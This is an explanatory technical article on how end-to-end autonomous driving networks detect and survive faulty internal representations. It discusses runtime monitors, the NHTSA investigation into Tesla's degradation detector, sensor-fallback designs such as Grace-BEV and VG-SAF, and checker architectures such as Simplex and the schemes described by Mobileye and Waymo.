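If the two features follow a normal distribution, the share of ordinary frames with a distance above a threshold t is e^(−t²/2). Each threshold gives a different trade between false alarms and missed faults:

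| Threshold | False alarms among ordinary frames | Dangerous errors caught | Harmless errors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.5% | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| 3 | 1.1% | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| 5 | 0.0004% | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

At 10 frames per second, a threshold of 3 would produce a false alarm about every 9 seconds, which no driver would tolerate. A threshold of 5 would produce one about every seven and a half hours, but it misses both dangerous errors. Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring several alarming frames in a row, but this delays the warning. It also helps only so much, because neighbouring frames look alike and false alarms therefore come in bursts. Real representations also have far more features and don't follow a normal distribution, so engineers would have to set the threshold from recorded drives instead of a formula.

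μ and Σ describe one version of the encoder. If retraining swaps the two numbers, so that the same frame becomes (0.5, 1.0), its distance from the old average is 7.9 and the alarm goes off even though the encoder has lost no information. Engineers would fix that by recomputing μ and Σ after each update. But if the update introduced a bad feature, the new statistics would include it and the monitor would treat it as normal.

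### Predicting risk from auxiliary outputs

An alarm should depend on how dangerous a situation is as well as how unusual it is. Training the monitor on consequences is one way to achieve this. The University of Waterloo thesis *Safety Risk Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems Under Perception Degradation* does so with its Total Risk predictor, which takes the auxiliary outputs of UniAD and ST-P3 as input.

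Predictors trained on severe conditions worked reliably in milder ones, but those trained on mild conditions failed "catastrophically" (the thesis's word) in severe ones. A likely reason is that mild conditions lie between normal driving and severe conditions, so a predictor trained on both extremes only has to interpolate. A predictor whose training examples never lost more than a tenth of their detected objects has to extrapolate to the loss of all of them.

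The practical advice for developers is to train on severe examples first, even if they have to be artificial. Training on milder faults did not carry over to more severe ones, so the method may miss a new fault that is worse than anything in the training set, and those are the faults for which a warning would matter most.

The thesis also found that outputs from the early stages carried the most informative signs of degradation. Early outputs, such as UniAD's tracks and map, may be more useful because later stages haven't yet smoothed over the encoder's errors. They aren't simple to interpret, though, because failed cameras left UniAD with no detections and ST-P3 with false ones. A rule that treats few detections as a sign of failure would work for UniAD but mislead on ST-P3.

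### Warnings from inside the driving network

Researchers have also trained monitors on the network's internal features. In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) used an early driving network that predicted speed and steering from video. They counted a failure whenever either prediction differed from the human driver's by more than a set amount, and trained the same kind of network to predict whether a failure would occur within the next two seconds.

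The researchers split about 150,000 recorded sequences from Switzerland into three equal parts, one to train the driving model, one to train the failure predictor and one for testing. The failure predictor needed its own data because a network makes fewer mistakes on the data it was trained on, so a predictor that learned from those mistakes would predict too few failures. The researchers defined failure by how much the model's driving differed from the human driver's, which is crude because a car can drive differently from a human and still be safe.

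A more recent method uses actual crashes and violations in simulation. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, attach a very small monitor to a finished driving network without changing the network's weights. The monitor reads three sets of internal vectors, which represent other road users, the map and the car's own motion and plan. It gives each vector x a danger score:

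ℓ = w · x + b

Each of the three sets has its own w and b. The monitor then combines the N scores into one:

g = log((e^ℓ₁ + … + e^ℓ_N)/N)

and converts g to a warning between 0 and 1 with r = 1/(1 + e^(−g)).

The paper uses this formula because a dangerous scene may contain only one dangerous thing. Suppose 49 of 50 vectors score −3 and one, for a pedestrian stepping into the road, scores 5. The plain average is −2.84, which gives a warning of only 0.06. The formula gives g = 1.10 and a warning of 0.75. Taking the highest score alone would also catch the pedestrian, but the formula performed better in the paper's comparison.

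To train the monitor, Liang and colleagues ran three driving networks in CARLA and marked every frame in the two seconds before a collision, a red-light or stop-sign violation, or a departure from the route. During training, the monitor also predicted which type of event was coming. They used 132 routes for training, 44 for choosing settings and 44 for testing.

The table below gives results at an alarm threshold that flags 5 per cent of frames with no failure coming. *AUC* is the chance that a random frame shortly before a failure gets a higher score than a random other frame, so guessing gives 0.5. The comparison method looks for sudden changes in the car's recent plans and controls.

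| Driving network | AUC, internal features | AUC, changes in plans | Failures with a warning | Average warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 0.833 | 0.715 | 49.7% | 0.70 s |
| UniAD | 0.868 | 0.751 | 72.5% | 1.12 s |
| VAD | 0.853 | 0.810 | 71.3% | 1.23 s |

The average counts a failure without a warning as zero seconds. Excluding those failures, warnings came roughly 1.4 to 1.7 seconds before the failure. At 15 metres per second, a car travels 21 metres in 1.4 seconds. Hard braking at 7 metres per second squared would stop it in 16 metres, so an automatic brake that reacts at once could avoid a stationary obstacle. A driver who needs a second to react would have 6 metres left to brake and hit the obstacle at about 12 metres per second.

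Internal features gave clearly higher AUC than changes in plans did, but their advantage in warnings is smaller. For VAD, the comparison method warned of 72.3 per cent of failures, slightly more than the internal features did, and its warnings came only 0.07 seconds later on average. Some warnings are also luck, because a frequent alarm will sometimes go off before a crash. Another comparison method had an AUC of 0.520 on UniAD, barely better than guessing, yet it warned of 48.9 per cent of failures.

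A 5 per cent false-alarm rate amounts to three minutes of false alarms in every hour of driving. When failures are rare, few of the monitor's alarms are correct. On DriveTransformer, the monitor flagged 30 per cent of the frames shortly before a failure. If the same rates applied on a real road, and one frame in 100,000 came shortly before a failure, about one flagged frame in 17,000 would be a correct warning. A car company would have to raise the threshold considerably, which would lose some of the warnings in the table.

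The monitor still worked on new roads. Liang and colleagues ran it on 220 new routes without changing its threshold. It warned of 69 to 72 per cent of failures and flagged 2.7 to 6.4 per cent of frames with no failure coming. On 20 routes from another CARLA benchmark, it warned of 50 to 68 per cent of failures. Reading the features took at most 2.67 per cent of the driving network's running time.

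Most of the useful signal came from the vectors for the car's own motion and plan. When Liang and colleagues removed these from the finished DriveTransformer monitor, the share of failures with a warning fell from 68.1 to 41.1 per cent on the new routes. Removing the map vectors had little effect. The monitor may therefore be detecting difficult manoeuvres, which is useful but different from detecting faulty features. Liang and colleagues didn't deliberately damage the sensors or weights, so their experiments can't show how well the monitor would detect a failing representation.

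### When the monitor fails with the network

A monitor that reads the shared representation is in effect another head, so the sensitivity rule applies to it too. Some errors in the representation won't change its danger score, and others will lower the score while the danger is rising.

Suppose the made-up car's monitor computes 2z₁ − 1 and raises an alarm when this score reaches 0.8. With the pedestrian ahead and a correct representation, the score is 1.0 and the alarm goes off. If a fault lowers z₁ by 0.4, the score drops to 0.2, so the same error that makes the car miss the pedestrian also keeps the alarm from going off.

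Hecker and colleagues describe a network that saves computation by sharing all but the last few layers between driving and failure prediction. Liang and colleagues' probe and the Waterloo predictor also depend on the driving network's encoder.

Damaged features can still reveal the damage. In the same example, the error that silenced the danger monitor has a Mahalanobis distance of 3.3, enough to trigger an alarm at a threshold of 3. Errors are harder to detect when they turn one ordinary scene into another, for example by replacing the features of a blocked road with those of an empty one, because every number then looks normal. The network's confidence doesn't necessarily help either. Glare made one of the vision-language models that Mammen and colleagues tested less accurate without making it noticeably less confident.

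A monitor outside the driving network can miss faults inside it. If a flipped bit corrupts the encoder, a monitor that reads only the camera image will still receive a sharp, well-lit view of the street and will raise no alarm. A monitor with its own encoder would have to compare its results with the driving network's to detect such a fault, and when the two differ, the system still needs a way to determine which is right.

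The average accuracy of a monitor hides this dependence. What counts is

P(failure without alarm) = P(failure) × P(no alarm | failure)

Suppose the driving network fails once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses 5 per cent of bad conditions overall. If the misses were unrelated to the network's failures, a failure without an alarm would occur once in 200,000 hours. If the monitor misses half of the conditions in which the network fails, a failure without an alarm would occur once in 20,000 hours. Only tests that make the driving network fail can measure the monitor's miss rate in those conditions.

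Engineers could check for faults in the stored weights by saving a few images together with the features that the intact encoder produces from them, then running those images again between normal frames. Any difference from the saved features beyond normal rounding points to a fault in the computer or its memory. The test can't detect failures caused by snow, because it doesn't use live images. It would also miss a feature that the encoder learned wrongly in training, because the saved features would contain the same error.

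### Tesla's warnings in poor visibility

The largest public case of a suspected monitor failure involves Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that requires the driver to supervise. In October 2024, after four crash reports, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began to examine how the software handles glare, fog and airborne dust. It upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. The agency is also looking at six more recent incidents.

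Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. It installed what NHTSA calls a "degradation detection system", a runtime monitor meant to recognise when the cameras can't see well enough and alert the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the monitor did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, in which the monitor failed to detect the problem or warned the driver too late. In each of these, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

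Tesla started work on an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, so it probably wouldn't have changed the other six. When NHTSA upgraded the inquiry, it didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla has said publicly that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the degradation caused by glare.

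The crashes can't show how often the monitor fails. A car that detected the glare and warned its driver in time probably didn't crash, so it wouldn't appear among the nine. Some crashes may also be missing from the count, because Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

Many of the questions in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, are about the alarm threshold. The agency asks for the cut-off points of two versions of the detector, along with their counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses. It also asks what Tesla changed to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real cases. Another question is about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, which matters because a correct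 alarm is little better than a missed one if the driver doesn't notice it.

The public record does not show whether Tesla's monitor and its vehicle detection shared a faulty representation. They may read the same internal features, or they may be separate networks that received the same washed-out images. In the second case, the shared cause lies in the cameras, and separating the features wouldn't have helped. NHTSA has asked Tesla for a detailed description of the detection software, which could answer this, with a reply due by 12 August 2026.

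A timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), published after a crash on 13 October, lists no recall or closure in the visibility investigation. NHTSA could still close it without finding a defect, or require a recall. Either way, outsiders may not learn the technical answer. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's public page were either completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

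## Designing a network that can lose one part

An alarm about a failing representation is most useful if the car can keep driving without the failed part. Graceful degradation lets a network run with a part missing, whereas test-time adaptation is meant to repair damaged features and protecting selected weights prevents some of the damage. Graceful degradation has four requirements. Engineers must be able to locate the fault, at least well enough to tell which part it affects. They must be able to disconnect that part so that its wrong values stop reaching the others. The rest of the network must work without it. Engineers must also know beforehand how well the reduced system performs, because that determines what the car may still do.

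Suppose losing the lidar halves the distance at which a car reliably detects obstacles, from 60 to 30 metres. If the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared with no delay, it can stop within 60 metres from a speed of √(2 × 7 × 60), or 29 metres per second. To stop within 30 metres, it has to slow to 20.5 metres per second. Designers can calculate this lower speed only if they have measured the detection distance without lidar.

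Dymond (2021), in *Graceful Degradation and Related Fields*, points out that "graceful degradation" has a second meaning in machine learning: limiting the drop in performance as inputs move away from the training data. A network can degrade gracefully in this sense and still fail completely when it loses a part. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, tested BEVFusion-MIT, a detector that combines cameras and lidar. Its mean average precision (mAP), a detection score from 0 to 100, fell from 66.9 to 50.0 in the densest simulated fog. It fell to 0.0 when the lidar stopped working, even though the cameras still worked.

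### Shutting down one program to save another

Conventional vehicle software can lose a part because its functions are separate programs. *Reliability Analysis of Gracefully Degrading Automotive Systems* (Weiss, Younessi and Steinhorst, 2023) analyses a scheme in which a few powerful computers run all of a car's applications, and each critical application has an inactive backup on another computer. If a computer fails, the backups start, and the system shuts down non-critical applications to make room for them. In one simulated mix of critical and non-critical applications, this cut the redundancy overhead by 80 per cent compared with running duplicates all the time. However, a non-critical application, such as entertainment, can stop because a computer it wasn't using fails.

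Predicting how a system will perform after a part fails takes work. Weiss and colleagues discuss an older method in which engineers calculate in advance which applications to run for every combination of failed computers. With ten computers there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and engineers have to redo the calculations whenever they add an application.

Stopping a car's music player doesn't change the brake controller's inputs, but a monolithic network has no such boundary between its parts. Removing some of its features gives later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. In the made-up car with two features, suppose engineers distrust z₁ and set it to 0 while a pedestrian is ahead. The pedestrian score drops from 1.10 to 0.10, the estimated distance doubles to 40 metres and the braking signal falls from 0.60 to 0.10. The heads can't represent a missing value, so zero has the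 same effect as an empty road. Setting z₁ to its average of 1.0 doesn't work either, because the car would then brake even on an empty road.

One solution is to train the network with a placeholder for an input that may be missing. *BADAS-3.0* (2026) describes a driving network that plans from one camera and, optionally, the car's recent motion. If the motion history is missing, learned "null tokens" replace it. Training can teach the later layers how to respond to those tokens, which it can't do for an arbitrary zero. But the placeholder covers only the motion history. All four of the network's heads read the same 2,048 vectors from the camera image, so a fault in those vectors still affects all four.

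### Training with sensors missing

In *modality dropout*, developers randomly remove a whole sensor's data from some training examples so the network can't rely on always having it. Zhang and colleagues used cameras and lidar together in half of the examples, only cameras in a quarter, and only lidar in a quarter.

Dropout alone worked badly on BEVFusion-MIT. It raised the network's score without lidar from 0.0 to 12.1, but lowered its score with all sensors working from 66.9 to 56.1. The network also did worse than the normally trained version in the four other failure tests, including the loss of all cameras (44.1 against 56.2). CMT, another detector trained with dropout, scored 69.7 with all sensors and 37.8 without lidar. CMT combines sensor data using attention and has about twice as many parameters, so the benefit of dropout seems to depend heavily on the network.

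Dropout also prepares a network mainly for the losses that training includes. When Zhang and colleagues left lidar-free examples out of training, their own design scored 5.2 without lidar, compared with 32.8 when trained on the mixture above. When they left out camera-free examples, its score without cameras fell from 63.6 to 34.8. A car with six cameras and one lidar has 2⁷ − 1 = 127 ways to lose at least one sensor, and training that removes either the lidar or all the cameras covers only two of them.

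### Grace-BEV's camera-only fallback

Zhang and colleagues' design, Grace-BEV, has two routes from the camera images to the BEV grid. Expert A uses lidar measurements to place image features on the grid, while Expert B places them without lidar. A small router reads summary statistics of the lidar features and outputs a number α between 0 and 1, which mixes the two:

F_image = αF_A + (1 − α)F_B

A fusion block then combines this mixture with the lidar's own features. It computes a weight between 0 and 1 for every number in the combined grid, and these weights can reduce unreliable values before they reach the detection head.

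Zhang and colleagues train the network in three phases. They first train the camera-only route, starting from an existing camera-only detector. They then freeze both backbones and train only the router and the fusion block, with modality dropout. Finally, they fine-tune the whole network at a much lower learning rate. The order matters because lidar gives such precise positions that a network trained on both sensors at once tends to make little use of the cameras.

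They added Grace-BEV to three detectors and tested each in five failure settings. The table shows mAP before and after:

| Sensor condition | BEVFusion-MIT | BEVFusion-AD | GraphBEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All working | 66.9 → 68.3 | 68.1 → 69.2 | 68.9 → 69.3 |
| Lidar reduced to 4 beams | 41.2 → 46.9 | 43.4 → 49.0 | 46.1 → 49.2 |
| No lidar | 0.0 → 32.8 | 0.0 → 34.7 | 0.0 → 34.2 |
| Lidar covers only 120 degrees | 20.2 → 41.1 | 21.1 → 42.1 | 20.9 → 42.8 |
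| Faulty lidar reflections from objects | 34.3 → 59.9 | 35.2 → 60.9 | 40.6 → 55.2 |
| No cameras | 56.2 → 63.6 | 57.3 → 65.7 | 59.2 → 64.2 |

All 18 scores improved. Grace-BEV adds 1.2 million parameters to each detector and, on BEVFusion-MIT, about 0.05 milliseconds per frame.

The full BEVFusion-MIT version scored 32.8 without lidar, about the same as the camera-only detector from the first phase, which scored 32.6. A network that has lost a sensor can hardly be expected to do much better than one that never had it.

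Changing the training order weakened this fallback severely:

| Training of BEVFusion-MIT with Grace-BEV | All sensors | No lidar | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything together | 41.6 | 4.8 | 12% |
| Camera-only phase skipped | 23.4 | 2.1 | 9% |
| Camera-only phase without a pre-trained detector | 64.2 | 17.6 | 27% |
| No separate phase for router and fusion | 65.1 | 21.4 | 33% |
| All three phases | 68.3 | 32.8 | 48% |

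The first two versions also did badly with every sensor working, so part of their weakness without lidar comes from poor overall training. But the share of the score kept without lidar also rises from about a tenth to about half, which poor overall training doesn't explain. In the third version, the score with all sensors working had mostly recovered, but the score without lidar was still little more than half that of the full method. A developer who tested only with all sensors working could easily miss this weakness.

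Grace-BEV is better at keeping the rest of the network working than at disconnecting the failed part. When the lidar fails completely, the average α falls from 0.81 to about 0.49, so Expert A still supplies nearly half of the mixture. Zhang and colleagues warn that α isn't a calibrated measure of lidar reliability. Their control experiments are also hard to reconcile with the 0.49 average. Fixing α at 0.5 gave a score of only 24.1 without lidar, yet a router that reads only lidar features should produce almost the same α, near 0.49, for every frame when the lidar returns nothing. Sending everything through Expert B gave 31.6, so the trained camera route accounts for nearly all of the recovery.

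The fallback also needs usable data from at least one sensor. The simulated snow degraded both camera and lidar data. At its worst, BEVFusion-MIT scored 0.5, and Grace-BEV raised that only to 2.5.

These results cover only detection. They don't show how well a planner would drive using the repaired grid, and an mAP of 32.8 doesn't give the detection distance that engineers would need to choose a safe speed.

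### Routing tested in closed-loop driving

A related design has driven in simulation. Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, train a camera expert and a lidar expert separately, freeze them, and then train the part that combines them and plans a path. Their system, VG-SAF, also tries to locate damage within a sensor's data. The training software adds artificial mud, glare or lidar gaps and records exactly which cells it damaged. From those records, each expert learns to output an unreliability value V for every cell, and the system multiplies the cell's features by

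exp(−ηV)

where η is a learned positive number. With η = 1, a cell with V = 0.1 keeps 90 per cent of its strength and one with V = 3 keeps 5 per cent. A second weight shifts trust between the whole camera and the whole lidar.

Tao and colleagues compared driving scores on 36 routes in CARLA, with faults that lasted for the whole route:

| Damaged sensor | Fixed equal weights | TransFuser | VG-SAF |
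|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 14.7 | 32.1 | 42.6 |
| Lidar | 16.2 | 36.4 | 44.9 |
| Both | 10.8 | 24.5 | 38.2 |

VG-SAF's advantage over TransFuser is between one and two standard deviations, and each figure averages only three runs. Most of the faults were of types included in VG-SAF's training, though the routes were new. Still, these results are evidence about driving, which Grace-BEV lacks. With a damaged camera and an undamaged lidar, a network using fixed equal weights did worse than a camera-only network with the same damaged camera, which scored 18.4, so a healthy second sensor doesn't help if the network combines the two badly.

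VG-SAF doesn't fully disconnect a sensor either, partly by design. Each sensor's trust weight never falls below 0.15, because a mostly ruined image may still contain a readable traffic light. At 90 per cent damage, the average weight on lidar cells fell from 0.25 to 0.01, but the average on camera cells fell only from 0.50 to 0.38. VG-SAF failed to locate the fault for one of the 13 types of damage, a shift in the camera's colours, which barely changed the camera's unreliability value.

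### PriorEye's spare memory

Attention makes it difficult to ignore a bad input, because its weights have to add up to one. Suppose a planner attends to 20 stored images and all of them are irrelevant, with a score of −6 each. The weight of each image is e⁻⁶ divided by the sum of all 20 such terms, or 1/20, so the images still receive all the attention between them. If the network adds one extra vector with a score of 0, the images' total weight becomes

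20e⁻⁶ / (20e⁻⁶ + 1) ≈ 0.05

and the extra vector takes the other 95 per cent.

To protect an end-to-end planner, *PriorEye* (Yeon, Ramtoula and De Martini, 2026) retrieves features of street-level photographs taken earlier along the planned route, about one every 5 metres for the next 100 metres. The planner can then take account of a stop sign hidden by snow on the lens. A second memory holds learned vectors that don't depend on the current scene, so attention can shift to them when the photographs are wrong.

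To test this, Yeon and colleagues replaced the photographs' features with those from a random place 500 metres away, replaced the positions, or replaced both. The scores below come from NAVSIM-v2, a planning benchmark that combines collisions, road and traffic-light compliance, progress and comfort. The same planner scored 44.9 without stored photographs.

| Stored photographs | Photographs only | With second memory | Attention on second memory |
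|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47.9 | 48.6 | 0.29 |
| Wrong images | 38.5 | 45.3 | 0.97 |
| Wrong positions | 45.2 | 46.6 | 0.65 |
| Both wrong | 39.0 | 45.4 | 0.99 |

When the planner was given wrong images, the second memory cut the drop in its planning score from 19.6 to 6.8 per cent. This kept the score slightly above that of a planner that never had such images, whereas without the second memory it fell well below. Of these designs, this one comes closest to disconnecting a faulty part, since the wrong images kept only 3 per cent of the attention.

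Images from another street are an easy fault to locate, however. A photograph of the right junction taken before someone moved the stop sign would match the camera view almost everywhere, and the attention might not shift. The second memory also protects only against faults in the stored photographs. The planner has no such substitute for its camera features, and heavy mud on the lens cut the full system's score from 48.6 to 32.8 and the score without PriorEye from 44.9 to 21.0. NAVSIM-v2 tests planning with real images and synthetic views from altered positions, but it doesn't test continuous closed-loop driving.

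### What a switched-off head takes with it

UniAD's later modules depend on its earlier ones, so an engineer can't simply turn off an earlier one. *PARA-Drive* (Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2024) rearranges UniAD so that the map, motion and occupancy heads sit next to the planner instead of in front of it. All four read the BEV grid, and the planner takes nothing from the other heads. A car can therefore run those three heads less often, or switch them off, without changing the planned path. With all three off, PARA-Drive ran 2.77 times as fast as UniAD.

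Switching off the map head is graceful degradation if the car has lost computing power, because it frees capacity for the planner, much as shutting down entertainment frees capacity for a critical application. But it does almost nothing about a fault in the shared features. The planned path is y_p = h_p(z) whether or not the map head is running, so if z contains a lane in the wrong place, that lane still affects the plan after it disappears from the screen. Switching off the map head may even make the car less safe, because a runtime monitor could have used the map to detect the error.

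Engineers can test whether the planner depends on a head's output by running the same frames with the head on and off and comparing the paths. If the paths are identical, the planner didn't depend on that output, though it may still use the same information from the grid. If they differ, the head contributed to driving, and the planner needs training without it.

Leaving a task out of training has a very different effect from switching off its head afterwards, as Weng and colleagues found with a planner that read only the grid:

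| Task left out of training | Collision rate | Path error | Off the road | Out of lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20% | 0.57 m | 0.32% | 1.20% |
| Map | 0.16% | 0.53 m | 0.71% | 3.03% |
| Occupancy | 0.64% | 0.82 m | 4.19% | 4.43% |
| Motion | 0.60% | 0.86 m | 4.05% | 4.49% |

The planner left its lane two and a half times as often when the network was trained without the map task, even though the planner never received a map at runtime. The map task had evidently shaped the grid that the planner used. The functions are therefore in the grid and cannot be switched on or off separately. When Weng and colleagues withheld the grid and left the planner with only a navigation command, the collision rate rose from 0.13 to 5.88 per cent. Giving it the motion head's internal vectors instead brought the rate back to 0.14 per cent, but those vectors also come from the grid, so they do not protect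 against an encoder fault.

These planning results are all open-loop, as *DriveTransformer* (2025) points out. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* removed modules from UniAD in closed-loop simulation. Driving scores fell substantially in every version without motion prediction. Without the map module, the score rose slightly but collisions became notably more frequent. Of those collisions, 55 per cent were with fixed structures. A car that lost its map module in traffic might therefore appear to drive normally until it reached a kerb or barrier.

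Removing UniAD's occupancy module raised the driving score by 17 per cent. The module, which was added for safety, triggers a final correction step when there is an obstacle ahead. That step can take more than 150 milliseconds, just when the system has the least time to react. Weng and colleagues also found that removing the correction cut the collision rate from 0.40 to 0.16 per cent in open-loop tests where delay doesn't count. They attribute the higher rate to the correction's tendency to produce zigzag paths near several objects.

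### Early exits and coarser answers

Delay is also the main reason to consider an *early exit*, an extra head attached partway through a network that produces an answer without running the remaining layers. If a planner has 40 layers that take 2 milliseconds each, an exit after layer 20 gives a path in 40 milliseconds instead of 80. A fault in layer 30 would not affect the early exit, because that layer's values never reach it, but a fault in layer 5 would corrupt both answers.

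UniAD's timing best shows how an early exit might help. In the closed-loop simulation, its driving score rose from 32.9 at one frame per second to 39.5 at 20. At its natural speed, which averaged 2.3 frames per second, it scored 30.7, less than the 33.5 it scored at a steady two. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* attributes the difference to a few very slow frames. An early exit could supply a rougher path on those frames, but the car would also have to skip the correction step, which comes after the network's own layers.

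An early exit adds another term to the training loss. The early layers have to prepare features for the later layers and also support a usable answer themselves, and the gradients from these two tasks may conflict. The early exit's rougher output also needs its own closed-loop tests, because difficult scenes are likely to take the longest and to need the later layers most. A timer or a hardware check can trigger the exit without relying on the network's confidence, which may stay high when the features are wrong.

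A network can also keep part of a function by giving a less specific answer. Dymond's example is a disaster-response drone that recognises flooded land but can't tell what kind of land lies under the water. A car could report "road user" when it can't tell a cyclist from a pedestrian. This helps only if the planner handles the broader label cautiously. Uber's test car in Tempe didn't do this with its label "other".

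## Fallbacks outside the network

An early exit or a spare memory is still part of the driving network and may depend on the same damaged features. Engineers therefore also add a second system outside the network that can reject the network's plan or take over the driving. This works only if the second system doesn't fail for the same reason as the network and the car has something safe to do instead.

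### A capable planner and a simple checker

The classic arrangement is the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A high-performance controller runs the system in normal operation and doesn't have to be proved correct. A simpler controller performs less well, but engineers can analyse it thoroughly. A decision module switches to the simple controller before the complex one can put the system in a state the simple one can't recover from.

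The decision module therefore has to act early. Suppose the simple controller can only brake in its lane, at 7 metres per second squared, and the module checks the plan every 0.1 seconds. The car is travelling at 15 metres per second towards a stopped van, and the plan is to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. Before the next check, the car would cover 1.5 metres and reach 15.2 metres per second, from which it would need another 16.5 metres to stop. The module can accept the plan if the van is at least 18 metres away. With checks every half second, the van would have to be at least 26 metres away.

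In general, the module accepts an action if the resulting state lies in R, the set of states from which the fallback can still keep the car safe. R depends on what the fallback can do. A car that brakes to a stop halfway through overtaking on a two-lane road is left facing oncoming traffic. A fallback that can only brake therefore rules out overtaking, unless engineers extend it to complete or abandon the manoeuvre.

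The module also needs the distance to the van. If it reads that distance from the driving network's representation, and the van is missing there, the module will accept almost any plan.

### One path through HySAFE-AI

Pitale and colleagues propose three components of this kind for an end-to-end driving network: a policy monitor, a safety evaluator and an arbitrator. Suppose the network is driving at 30 metres per second on a motorway, and its top-ranked path is a 90-degree turn, one of the failures in their table. Suppose also that the turn has a radius of 10 metres.

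The policy monitor estimates whether the planner is currently reliable. It checks for out-of-distribution inputs, uncertain predictions and predictions that are inconsistent over time, and a learned verifier compares the path with the navigation command. If the road looks ordinary and the planner's predictions have low uncertainty, the path may pass.

The safety evaluator checks the path against rules and physics. At 30 metres per second, a turn with a radius of 10 metres needs a sideways acceleration of v²/R = 30²/10 = 90 metres per second squared. Tyres on a dry road manage about 8. The tightest turn the car could make at this speed therefore has a radius of about 113 metres, so the evaluator rejects the path.

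The arbitrator then picks the path with the highest confidence among those that passed both checks. If none passed, it needs a prepared alternative, such as a stopping manoeuvre. Ranking by confidence is risky because a network's confidence can stay high even when its input images get worse.

The same physics check gives these results for some other paths:

| Proposed path | Acceleration needed | Physics check |
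|---|---|---|
| 90-degree turn at 30 m/s | 90 m/s², sideways | rejects |
| Four-second lane change at 30 m/s | about 1.4 m/s², sideways | accepts |
| The same lane change into oncoming traffic | about 1.4 m/s², sideways | accepts |
| Straight through an undetected pedestrian | 0 | accepts |
| Hard stop for a pedestrian who isn't there | 7 m/s², braking | accepts |

The physics check catches plans that no car could carry out, but it can't catch a smooth path through a pedestrian, because the path is physically possible and only the system's representation of its surroundings is wrong. A safety-margin rule would catch the plan if the evaluator had the pedestrian's correct position. The policy monitor might catch it if the damaged features looked unusual, but it could miss features that resemble an empty road.

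Pitale and colleagues say the benefit is that single points of failure in the fault tree become dual or multiple ones. This seems right for the impossible turn, since the planner and the physics check would both have to fail. For the pedestrian, one encoder error could defeat every check if they all depend on the same encoder. Pitale and colleagues acknowledge that the extra computation may add delay. At 30 metres per second, a vehicle travels 1.5 metres in 50 milliseconds. They report no experiment that measures how many bad paths the three components stop.

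### What the companies describe

Several companies say their products include a checker or a second driving system. As described, the designs differ most in which inputs the checker uses.

GM's design shares the most between the network and its fallback. In *Compound AI*, Agarwal (2026), who directs GM's onboard autonomy work, describes sensor encoders whose shared representations feed both a path generator and decoders that produce readable tracks and maps. Guardrails then test the path against physics, drivable space and safety margins, and Agarwal writes that they can use the decoders' outputs. A guardrail that did so would get its map of drivable space from the same encoders as the path. It could still catch a path that contradicts the map, but it would miss an obstacle that the encoders had lost.

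Agarwal argues that the readable outputs make the system easier to test and debug, which is plausible but a different benefit from redundancy. GM also plans to base its whole range, from basic driver assistance to driverless cars, on one general system. Improvements would then reach every product, and a bad feature might too. The account includes no measurements.

NVIDIA says its end-to-end system does the core driving in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, while a parallel classical system with its own safety-certified perception and planning adds redundancy and guardrails. The end-to-end system runs Alpamayo, which is from the same family as the model whose explanations changed in fog and darkness. NVIDIA also claims redundancy across sensing, planning and execution. Separate perception would protect the classical system from a flipped weight or a bad retraining in the end-to-end network, but not from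 low sun if both systems relied on the same cameras.

Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance chips and software, tries to separate the sensors as well. In its True Redundancy scheme, one subsystem builds a model of the surroundings from cameras alone and another builds one from radar and lidar. The company also describes a Primary-Guardian-Fallback method for combining three systems. The guardian checks whether the primary system's output is valid, and the car uses the fallback's output if it isn't.

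The combined answer is wrong only if at least two of the primary, guardian, and fallback are wrong. Either the primary errs and the guardian accepts its answer, or the guardian rejects the primary's answer and the fallback errs. If each is wrong once in 1,000 decisions and their errors are independent, the combination is wrong about three times in a million. This rate depends heavily on the assumption that the errors are independent.

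Waymo describes a separate onboard validation layer that verifies the paths its generative model produces. According to Waymo (2026), this layer is itself AI-based, monitors every proposed path and is "non-negotiable" for driverless operation at scale. The company was arguing against its competitors at the time. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, warned in an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that growing reliance on single end-to-end systems is risky because even the best models still hallucinate.

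A forum post, *AI driver learns in simulated environments*, quotes Waymo's AI blog as listing "signals for trajectory validation" among the outputs of the World Decoder, which also generates the paths. If that second-hand quotation is accurate, the validation layer may receive some information from the model it is checking, and so not be fully separate from it. The layer could still have other inputs, and the quotation doesn't show how much weight it gives these signals.

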